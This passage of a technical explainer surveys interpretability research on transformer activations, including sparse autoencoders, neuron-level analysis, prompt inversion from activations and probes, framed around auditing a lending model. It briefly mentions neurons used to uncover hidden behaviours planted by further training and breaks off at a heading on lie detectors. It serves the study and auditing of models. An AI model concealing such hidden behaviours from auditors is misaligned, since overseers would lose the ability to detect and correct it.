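To find out where the pieces merge, Busigin and Pinter copied the output of one component at a time from a successful case into a failed one. When the two cases shared their second piece, copying the output of the second layer's attention block closed 53% of the gap. When they shared their first piece, copying the attention output closed only 1%, but copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. Attention therefore passes on a signal about the first piece, and the feed-forward block combines it with the second. The value vectors carried almost all of this signal, and copying the attention weights had a negligible effect, much as in the "bank" example. The attention and feed-forward blocks played the same roles in twelve models from eight families, within the first 6% to 30% of the layers. The study could not include words that have no single token, such as most unusual surnames, because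 they have no intact version for comparison.

Feucht and colleagues studied such words by training probes, which are simple classifiers, to recover nearby tokens from a vector in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At the last token of a name or a split word, the probes quickly stopped identifying the preceding tokens, and even the token at that position. For example, "Northeastern" is split into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and the probes soon fail to identify "astern" from its own vector. This did not happen at other tokens. A failed probe shows only that a simple classifier cannot read the information, which may survive in another form. But for a name in a loan file, the vector at the last token is a better place to look than the vector at the first.

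Information about whole clauses can also collect at tokens that mean little themselves. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found a direction in the residual stream that tracked whether a film review was positive. Removing this direction at every token eliminated 76% of a small model's above-chance accuracy, and removing it only at commas eliminated 36%. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, report that deleting articles, commas and other minor words from prompts consistently lowered scores on two benchmarks. This evidence is less direct because the deletions also make the text unlike the model's training data.

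Models vary widely in how much they rely on punctuation. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three small models to answer logic questions, then set selected vectors to zero. In GPT-2, the vectors at full stops and question marks were necessary and sufficient for good answers in five of twelve layers. The same was true of one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and none in a Gemma model. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a result about punctuation in one model applies to another.

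### The first token and the last layers

The first position in a text is the most extreme case of a vector losing information about its token. Sun and colleagues placed every vocabulary item at the first position in seven Llama and Qwen models. In each model, over 98% of the items developed "massive activations", a few entries that are orders of magnitude larger than normal. Once the model normalises such a vector, these entries dominate and the result is nearly constant, whatever the token was. The first position can attend only to itself, so the attention block applies the same linear transformation to it in every text, which pushes very different tokens towards the same result.

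*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the change in Qwen3-4B to a single early layer, after which the first position's vector is almost the same for different inputs. Researchers have not settled the details. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that one explanation from earlier that year holds for only a few models, and attributes the effect to a single entry in the input to one feed-forward block.

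Many heads also give the first position a large share of their attention, a pattern researchers call an attention sink. On a map of attention weights, the first token of a loan file would look very important even if it were "The". Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-weight models with different designs and found that sinks do not depend on massive activations. An extra normalisation step cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but their measure of sink frequency fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%.

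In later layers, vectors increasingly reflect the token that comes next. In *Isotropy Cliffs*, Coskun, Rottach and colleagues (2026) followed the vector at the last position of multiple-choice questions through five open models. In Llama-3.1-8B, converting that vector directly into an answer gave the correct letter 47% of the time after layer 16 and 89% of the time one layer later. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose from 33% to 96% between layers 23 and 24. These figures come from one set of school science questions, with four worked examples in each prompt. If lending decisions behave similarly, the vector at the end of a prompt would indicate "deny" well before the last layer and would carry little information about the word or punctuation mark at that position.

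### How much of a vector comes from context

Ethayarajh made the first widely cited measurements of these changes, using ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. One measure, self-similarity, is the average cosine similarity between the vectors of the same word in different sentences. It is 1 if context has no effect. In all three models, self-similarity generally fell from lower to higher layers. In the toy model, it falls to 0.88 for "bank" after one attention block.

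Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had among the lowest self-similarity, although they have few dictionary meanings. If a model only chose between a handful of senses for each word, the vectors for these words would vary little. Ethayarajh also found that the best single fixed vector for a word explained, on average, less than 5% of the variation between the word's vectors in every layer of every model. This figure is corrected for how similar all vectors are to each other. The correction matters most for GPT-2, where the uncorrected figure was about 30% in most layers. The occurrences of a word still had something in common, since they were more similar to each other than to other words.

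The correction was needed because the vectors were crowded into a narrow cone. If they pointed evenly in all directions, the average cosine similarity between two randomly chosen words would be about 0. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer. Researchers call this unevenness anisotropy.

Later work suggests that vectors do not always crowd together more with each layer. In *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025), the similarity between random words in Llama models jumped in the second layer and then declined. Coskun and colleagues instead measured how evenly the variation is spread over all dimensions, using only the last position. The variation became more evenly spread through the early layers, then sharply less so at the same layer where the answers separated into clusters.

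The explanation for crowding has also changed. Early studies treated it as a defect of training, often blaming rare tokens. But *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (2023) found it in models that process characters, in models for other kinds of data, and even in untrained layers, and suggests that self-attention itself may produce it. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) review reasons to think that crowding can be useful. One is that vectors that form clear clusters cannot also be spread evenly. Coskun and colleagues tested this by making the vectors more even just after the drop. The clusters failed to form properly and accuracy fell significantly, so at least some of the crowding seems to be part of how these models reach an answer.

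### Why cosine similarity misleads

When all the vectors in a space point in roughly the same direction, a high cosine similarity is weak evidence that two of them have related meanings. A large entry shared by every vector can cause this, even though it doesn't help tell them apart. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at a right angle and have a cosine of 0, while (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are opposites and have a cosine of −1. Adding a third entry of 10 to each vector raises the first cosine to 100/101, or about 0.99, and the second to 99/101, or about 0.98.

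Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found something similar in real models. In two layers of XLNet, a model from 2019, one of 768 dimensions accounted for over 99% of the average similarity between random tokens. These "rogue" dimensions also determined which pairs looked similar. After the researchers removed one dimension from BERT's eleventh layer, the new similarities explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones.

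The rogue dimensions that dominated cosine similarity mattered much less to the models' behaviour. When Timkey and van Schijndel set each dimension to zero in turn, other dimensions changed the predictions more. An auditor who compared two applications by cosine similarity could thus be measuring a part of the vector that has little effect on the decision. A simple remedy is to standardise each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which brought the similarities closer to human judgements of word meaning.

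Cosine similarity works well for some models, and *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) offers a way to tell which. The study compared 19 similarity measures on sentence vectors from 19 models. In models where no single dimension held more than 1% of the total variance, the best alternative to cosine improved the correlation with human labels by only 0.001. The improvement averaged 0.055 in the nine models above that limit, which included Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Most models built for document search fell below the limit, because their training spreads the vectors out. Removing the dominant directions from the models above the limit largely restored cosine's performance, but also removed any other information in those directions. Even the best measure captures only whether people find two sentences similar in meaning, not whether the model treats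 them alike.

### Association tests in context

These problems also affect tests for stereotypes. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares the cosine similarities of fixed word vectors, but a contextual model has a different vector for "John" in every sentence. In 2019, May and colleagues introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which places each word in a bland sentence such as "This is John" and applies the WEAT formula to the resulting vectors. Timkey and van Schijndel note that May and colleagues came to question cosine similarity after finding that bias scores differed between contexts.

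A rogue dimension can produce such discrepancies even when the vectors encode no stereotype. Timkey and van Schijndel found that these dimensions correlate strongly with a token's position in the text and with punctuation. Suppose that the first two entries of a vector represent career and family, and that the third depends only on position. "Career" is (1, 0, 10) and "family" is (0, 1, 2), with different third entries because the words appear at different positions in their sentences. Two names that lean towards neither career nor family have the vectors (1, 1, 10) and (1, 1, 2).

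| Name | Cosine with "career" | Cosine with "family" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 10) | 0.995 | 0.930 | 0.065 |
| (1, 1, 2) | 0.853 | 0.913 | −0.060 |

The test would associate the first name with careers and the second with family. The effect size does not indicate how small these differences are, because it divides by their standard deviation. The association could disappear or reverse if the sentences changed, or if the tokeniser split one name into more pieces than another, which would shift the token positions. In a model such as Qwen3-4B, which has no special marker at the start of a text, all names that opened the sentence would have nearly the same vector.

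Guo and Caliskan's Contextualized Embedding Association Test (CEAT), from 2021, replaces SEAT's fixed sentences with a large random sample of real ones. It calculates the effect size thousands of times and reports both the distribution and an overall average. The distribution shows how much the result depends on context, which SEAT does not show. But CEAT still relies on cosine similarity, and its average depends on the collection of sentences, the layer, and which piece of a split word supplies the vector. Two auditors could therefore make different reasonable choices and reach different conclusions about the same model.

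### Two interpretation methods that failed

*LLMs Explain't* (Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues, January 2026) describes two failed attempts to find out how language models represent abstraction, such as the relation between "Labradoodle" and "dog". The researchers had expected established methods to work, and added controls to check the methods' assumptions.

Researchers using the first method infer relations between words from attention weights. If a head gives a large weight to "dog" at the position of "Labradoodle", a researcher may conclude that the head links a breed to its species. This conclusion assumes that the vectors at those positions still represent those words. Abdelhalim and colleagues found that by the middle layers, the cosine similarity between a position's vector and the token's original embedding had dropped substantially. They also shuffled the token embeddings, added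 noise to the attention scores and swapped positions. The attention maps still looked linguistically meaningful, so their appearance could not be evidence of a real relation.

The second method, property inference, trains a simple model to predict human-readable properties from a word's vector, such as whether the word names an animal. Researchers often take accurate predictions as evidence that the vector encodes the properties. Abdelhalim and colleagues applied the method to BERT's input embeddings and three published lists of properties, then repeated the experiment with the properties shuffled. They also estimated the upper limit of each score by predicting each list from itself.

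| List of properties | Real properties | Ceiling | Shuffled properties | Ceiling when shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

Meaningless properties should be unpredictable, and completely random values scored only 0.01. The shuffled lists scored higher because they kept the sparsity and value ranges of the originals, which the method can exploit. In another test, replacing each word's correct category with a random one lowered the McRae score only from 0.25 to 0.23. Abdelhalim and colleagues conclude that high scores reflect the structure of the data rather than knowledge in the vectors.

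The shuffled scores are less than half as high as the real ones in all three cases, although the paper describes them as nearly the same. Some of the real score may therefore reflect meaning, but the method cannot measure how much. The small effect of random categories is also less surprising if categories make up only a few of the many properties on each list. The controls do show that a good prediction score is not enough by itself, so anyone who reports one should also report the score for shuffled data.

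The attention result comes without figures, and its main measurement is a cosine similarity, which rogue dimensions could raise or lower on their own. Other studies still support the underlying point. Feucht and colleagues used trained probes instead of cosines and found that token identity is lost, but only at the last tokens of names and split words, so the loss may be less general than *LLMs Explain't* suggests. Busigin and Pinter's experiments show that attention can carry identifiable information from one position to another, even though we can't tell from the weights alone what that information is.

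The two failures apply to decoder-only models to different degrees. The property experiment used only BERT's input embeddings, which contain no information from the surrounding text, so it does not test whether properties can be read from later layers of a model like Llama. The objection to attention maps applies more widely because every transformer mixes information between positions in the same basic way. If a lender used a map of attention weights to explain a refusal, a large weight from "deny" to "late payments" would not establish that late payments were the reason.

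## How many concepts share one vector

An auditor looking for "debt-to-income ratio" in a vector of 4,096 numbers has to assume something about how the vector stores it. Most current methods treat the vector as a sum of directions, one for each property. Such a property, called a feature, might be as concrete as "this text is in French" or as abstract as "this applicant is a poor risk". Researchers have no agreed test for what counts as a feature.

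### The linear representation hypothesis

The idea goes back at least to the "king" and "queen" offsets of word2vec. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, gave it the form that most later work uses, in which an activation h is

h = x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + … + xₘfₘ.

Here fᵢ is the direction of feature i, and xᵢ is its strength, which is zero when the feature is absent. Elhage and colleagues expect models to favour this format because layers consist mostly of dot products. If a feature has a direction, a neuron in the next layer can detect it in one step, whereas a more complicated code might take several layers to read.

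Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list many properties that seem to fit the hypothesis, including the sentiment of film reviews, the latitude and longitude of places, and the release dates of books. They distinguish a strong version, in which every feature has a direction, from a weak one, in which some do. The weak version is hard to refute, because a failure with one feature or model does not rule out success with others.

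A failed search may also mean that the researcher looked for the wrong feature. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, simple classifiers for distinguishing black pieces from white ones reached only 62% to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the classifiers instead identified whether a piece belonged to the player about to move. An auditor who fails to find "minority neighbourhood" in a lending model could likewise be looking for the wrong feature.

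Models lay some properties out on curves, so the strong version of the linear hypothesis, that every feature is a single direction, is false. Days of the week and months of the year form circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and the numbers in two-digit addition form spirals in several models. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on the unit circle, with Monday at (1, 0). Tuesday is then at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Someone who measured only the first coordinate could not tell Tuesday from Sunday. Any other single direction would either confuse some pair of days or put the days out of calendar order. Two directions together solve the problem, so the hypothesis can still be called linear if it allows a feature to occupy a plane.

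Even a feature with one direction can need two vectors, one for adding it and one for measuring it. Suppose that high debt is stored along (1, 0) and late payments along (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of these directions is 0.6, so measuring debt with (1, 0) would also pick up late payments. Measuring with (1, −0.75) avoids this, because its dot product is 1 with the debt direction and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with the late-payments direction. But adding (1, −0.75) to an activation would change both features. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that researchers often treat these two kinds of vector as one, and that the hypothesis is a family of claims that need separate evidence.

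### Three features in two dimensions

If every feature had a direction at right angles to the rest, a vector of 4,096 numbers could hold only 4,096 features. Elhage and colleagues showed in small networks that a model can store more, but the features then interfere with each other somewhat. They called this superposition. Others had proposed the idea earlier, and related mathematics is much older.

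"Toy Models of Superposition" describes an experiment in which a network learned to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually all present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Rare features can share dimensions because they seldom occur together.

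The simplest case has three unit directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−½, √3/2), f₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

For example, three features might represent high debt, late payments and a poor neighbourhood. An auditor can try to read each one by taking the dot product of the token's vector with that feature's direction.

| Features present, each at strength 1 | Vector | Reading of f₁ | Reading of f₂ | Reading of f₃ |
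|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debt | (1, 0) | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| High debt and late payments | (½, √3/2) | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one feature is present, the readings are correct after a nonlinear function replaces negative numbers with zero. When two are present, each reads at half its true strength. When all three are present, the file looks the same as one with none of them.

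The last row also means that adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the vector unchanged, because the three directions add up to zero. For example, strengths of (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) both give (1, 0). The first describes an applicant whose only problem is debt, while the second also includes late payments and a poor neighbourhood. Even an auditor who knew the three directions and the vector exactly could not tell which description was correct.

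If we assume the model uses as few features as possible at a time, the right answer is (1, 0, 0). Elhage and colleagues point to compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics in which one can often recover a long list of numbers from a shorter one if most entries in the long list are zero.

Interference is also weaker in more dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, compared with −0.5 in the example. If 20 other features were present at strength 1, they would typically change a reading by about √20/64, or 0.07. The number of directions that can be nearly at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that exponential growth is still possible when a later layer must read every feature using a weighted sum. These results are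 about what a network could store, and Elhage and colleagues said it was unclear how much of their toy models would carry over to real ones.

### Learning a dictionary of features

In practice, nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to learn them from a large collection of activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard version. An encoder turns the activation x into a long list z, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

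z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)  and  x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the dictionary, and the matching entry of z is its strength. Training adjusts the matrices to minimise

L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|,

averaged over many activations. The first term measures the rebuilding error, and the second penalises the total strength used, with λ setting the balance. In the example with three directions, (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) both rebuild (1, 0) perfectly, but the penalty is λ for one and 4λ for the other. An ideal SAE therefore reports debt alone. If the applicant's true strengths were (2, 1, 1), the report would be wrong and the rebuilding error would still be zero.

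Some newer designs replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries, such as keeping only the k largest entries of z (TopK). Dictionaries are large. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, used 32 directions per dimension, or 73,728 for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Llama-3-8B.

The method has produced convincing individual features. The best known, from a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers increased its strength, the model wrote more about the bridge. But an audit also requires some assurance that the dictionary isn't missing important features the model uses.

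### Different dictionaries from one model

If a model had one true set of features, two SAEs trained on it should find roughly the same set. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and varying only the random starting weights. They then paired each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other to maximize average similarity. An entry counted as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the corresponding vectors of the same partner.

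Only 42% of the 32,768 entries were shared between runs. For a dictionary of about 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. Adding more runs increased the number of matches only slowly. Among nine dictionaries for the Pythia model, about 35% of the entries in any one appeared in none of the other eight.

At least one of the unmatched entries was meaningful. It responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict fairly accurately when the entry would be active. The other dictionary had no close equivalent, so an auditor who searched only that dictionary might conclude that the model being audited did not represent this feature.

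The instability depends on the SAE's design. Older SAEs with the penalty shown above agreed more often, and earlier studies of small dictionaries for GPT-2 found that over 90% of entries were shared. Agreement fell as dictionaries grew, which makes it seem less likely that a larger dictionary will settle on the true features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the space but does not list the features the model uses.

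A dictionary's size also changes what each entry covers. A small dictionary might have one entry for loans, while a larger one might have separate entries for mortgages, car loans and student loans. Researchers call this feature splitting. In a related fault, feature absorption, a general entry stops responding to cases that a specific entry covers. For example, an entry for words beginning with L can stay at zero for "lion" because "lion" has its own entry. A "debt" entry with this fault could stay at zero on a file full of payday loans.

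### Good scores without the right features

Researchers usually judge an SAE by how well it rebuilds activations and how easily people or language models can describe its entries. Korznikov and colleagues tested the first measure on artificial data whose true directions they knew. They generated 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and combined about 20 at a time, using some far more often than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were common ones, which is a problem for an audit if the feature of interest is rare.

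In an easier version where every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, so the method can succeed. The other three designs recovered almost none of them, though they explained about 67% of the variance.

One experiment used real activations from Gemma-2-2B, where the true features are unknown, to compare ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with restricted versions whose directions or activity patterns were random or stayed close to random starting values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 and the ordinary SAEs 0.90 for how easily a language model could describe the dictionary entries. In a test of editing facts, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72. These results are weaker evidence against SAEs than they seem, because one restricted version let each direction move until its cosine similarity with the random start fell to 0.8, which leaves room for a learned component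 0.6 times as long as the whole vector. Even so, the scores barely distinguish the ordinary SAEs from the restricted versions.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of the same average and spread, then trained SAEs on the results. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each sampled entry and used it to judge whether highlighted words activated that entry. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped.

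This is possible because a random network still passes on information about its input. An entry that responds only to the word "loan" is easy to describe, whether or not the model has learned anything about lending. When Heap and colleagues measured how many distinct tokens activated each entry, they did find that entries became less tied to single tokens in later layers of the trained model, but not in those of the randomised ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a 2009 brain-imaging study in which standard statistics showed apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. It recommends testing every explanation against an explicit alternative, such as a random network.

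A separate problem is that the dictionary rebuilds activations incompletely. On Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary SAE explained about 85% of the variance, but the missing part can matter more than its size suggests. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) estimated how much a model's predictions worsen when one layer's activations are replaced with the version rebuilt by one of the best SAEs of the time. The predictions usually became as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The conversion to computing power is rough, and newer SAEs may do better. If a neighbourhood's effect on a loan decision passed through the missing part, an auditor could not find it by inspecting the dictionary's entries.

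### The case for reading neurons directly

In late 2026, several researchers argued that this second network is often unnecessary because the neurons in the model's own feed-forward blocks are readable. Elhage and colleagues had explained why neurons might differ from the entries of the residual stream. Rotating the residual stream and undoing the rotation in the weights does not change the model's behaviour, so the stream's individual entries have no privileged meaning. The nonlinear function in a feed-forward block, however, acts on each neuron separately, which can encourage features to line up with neurons.

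Early attempts to interpret individual neurons had poor results. Many neurons responded to apparently unrelated inputs, a property known as polysemanticity. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, an automated study at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons by its most generous measure. Superposition offered an explanation for polysemanticity, and researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

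Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, changed position in an October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, counted separately because positive and negative values can have different jobs. Cammarata argues that most apparent mixtures of meanings grew from one original meaning. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

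According to the essay, these figures are preliminary and depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that is one job or three is partly a matter of judgement.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed in November with more formal tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They then used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

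- A language model used them to judge whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text.
- Activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off. This test covered only strong activations.
- Text written to match a description activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

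These tests are much stronger than asking whether a description sounds right, but the 95% figure comes from an easy comparison. It is easier to distinguish a passage about Colorado from random text than from a passage about Utah.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, measured what a neuron contributes to the output rather than what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The two topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely. Measured by contribution, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron could still contribute different things on different occasions, so the figure does not mean that 99% of neurons have a single meaning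 in every context.

Some earlier pessimism about neurons may have come from measuring in the wrong place. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that was enough to select between verb forms such as "is" and "are". Previous comparisons had used the output of the feed-forward block, where the neurons are already mixed together. Using the neurons themselves made the sets about 100 times smaller. With a better method for ranking neurons, around 200 were almost enough to reproduce the model's behaviour, which is similar to the number of SAE features needed.

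### What defenders of superposition can answer

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one possible explanation for it. A model could have readable neurons and still represent many features in superposition in its residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects this combination, arguing that the residual stream has a greater need for compression and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.

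Llama 3 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in total, and each adds its own vector to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. At most 4,096 of those vectors can be at right angles to one another. An auditor who had only a saved residual-stream vector therefore could not work out which neurons had produced it, even if they knew what every neuron did. An auditor with the whole model could record the neurons' activity directly.

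The number of neurons involved also makes auditing difficult. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token to limit the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. inneratom-ai also notes that Tigges and colleagues left untouched one block that every token passes through. Counting that block's neurons raises the share kept in their model from about 8% to about 18%.

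Nobody has yet independently tested the 90% estimate, although inneratom-ai plans to. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that it is unknown whether the techniques apply to companies' private models, but that at least some of the work probably transfers.

If the dissenters are right, auditing would be easier in one respect. The units to inspect would be part of the model itself, so two auditors would start from the same list. They would not have to choose a random seed or deal with what a second network leaves unexplained. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received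 further training.

The auditor would still have to examine hundreds of thousands of active neurons for each token of a loan file. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a refusal might also depend on many neurons. Even a readable neuron can leave out the important detail. For example, the "John" neuron's activation does not indicate which John the text is about.

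### Every prompt leaves a distinct vector

All of these methods try to break a vector into meaningful parts. Researchers have also studied whether the whole vector preserves the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability one, any two different prompts give different final vectors at the last position. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. Many researchers had assumed that some of the text was lost, because normalisation and several other operations in a transformer can map different inputs to the same output.

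The proof applies to decoder-only transformers with a finite vocabulary and maximum length. It assumes that the model's operations are real-analytic, a strict form of smoothness, and that training starts from random weights drawn from a continuous distribution and takes a finite number of ordinary gradient steps. For any two different prompts, the squared distance between their final vectors is then a real-analytic function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, and the initial weights have zero probability of being in that set. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. They then show that the probability of the weights being in the set is still zero after the gradient steps.

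The theorem has exceptions. If someone gives two tokens identical rows in the embedding table, swapping one for the other changes nothing. Rounding weights to a few bits breaks the theorem's smoothness assumption, although tests on rounded models found no collisions. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) cautions that "invertible" here applies only to vectors that come from real token sequences.

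Different vectors may be very close. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-position vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two vectors was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last. In a harder test on GPT-2 small and Gemma3-1B, they took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and added every possible next token to each. They compared more than 343 billion pairs per model and again found no identical vectors.

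The SIPIT algorithm recovers a prompt from the model's weights and the vectors at every position in one layer. Because of the causal mask, the first vector depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that vector. It then repeats the search at each later position, keeping the recovered tokens fixed. In the worst case it would try the whole vocabulary at each position, but it uses gradients to try likely tokens first.

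SIPIT exactly recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 small, in 28 seconds on average. On a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered 50 prompts of 10 tokens each, trying about 270 candidate tokens per position, or about 0.2% of the vocabulary. The theorem implies that the last vector alone identifies the prompt, but nobody has an efficient algorithm for recovering the prompt from that vector. Stored activations are a privacy risk for a lender because, as Nikolaou and colleagues argue, they can amount to a copy of the applicant's file.

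### Why recovery does not show use

Nikolaou and colleagues suggest that their result gives audits a sound basis, because if a method fails to find something in a vector, the cause cannot be missing information. But a successful recovery is much less informative, since the theorem also holds for an untrained model with random weights. Such a model has learned nothing about loans, yet it still preserves the applicant's neighbourhood. If almost every possible model preserves the neighbourhood, finding it in a particular model is no evidence of discrimination.

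Suppose the final vector has two entries, one for debt and one for neighbourhood, and an applicant's vector is (0.6, 1). One model scores "deny" with the weights (2, 0) and gets 1.2. Another uses (2, 1) and gets 2.2. An auditor can recover the same facts from the vector in both cases, but the applicant's neighbourhood raises the "deny" score only in the second model.

With two entries and one weighted sum, an auditor can see the difference immediately from the weights. In a real model, dozens of nonlinear operations separate a vector in the middle layers from the decision, so the auditor has to change the part of the vector that seems to represent the neighbourhood, rerun the remaining layers and see whether the decision changes.

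## Methods that read a vector

An auditor has to find the part of a vector that seems to represent the neighbourhood before they can change it. Sparse autoencoders are one way to look for it. The methods in the table below do not need a dictionary of features, and they differ mainly in how much they can express.

| Method | What the auditor supplies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A vector, plus labelled examples of one property | The probability that the property is present |
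| Lens | A vector | A ranked list of vocabulary tokens |
| Activation oracle | A vector and a question | An answer in words |
| Natural language autoencoder | A vector | A description in words, and a measure of how well the description rebuilds the vector |
| Example-writing metamodel | A vector or a direction | Texts that produce a similar vector in the model |

A richer output can reveal things nobody thought to look for, but it can also include more content that did not come from the vector.

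### Probes

To build a probe, or simple classifier, for the neighbourhood, an auditor collects loan files with known census tracts, runs the model on them and records the vector h at a chosen layer and position. Logistic regression, a common choice, then finds weights w and a constant b that make

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

close to 1 for files from mostly minority tracts and close to 0 for the rest. The auditor checks the result on files that played no part in the fitting.

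The earlier applicant has the vector (0.6, 1), where the second entry stands for neighbourhood. With w = (0, 4) and b = −2, the probe gives a weighted sum of 2 and a p of 88%. The result is the same whether or not the model's decision depends on that entry. An accurate probe therefore shows only that a weighted sum can recover the neighbourhood from this layer, on files like the ones tested.

High accuracy can also come more from the probe than from the vectors. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed a check called a control task. To test a probe that predicts parts of speech, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, the same at every occurrence, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe can learn random labels only by memorising which word has which. They defined "selectivity" as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random ones. If a probe scores 97%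 on real labels and 93% on random ones, its selectivity is only 4 points, and the 97% is weak evidence that the vectors encode parts of speech. Linear probes tended to be more selective than small neural networks.

A control task would expose a neighbourhood probe that had memorised street names, but not one that had picked up a correlated property, such as income, instead of neighbourhood.

### What lie detectors detect

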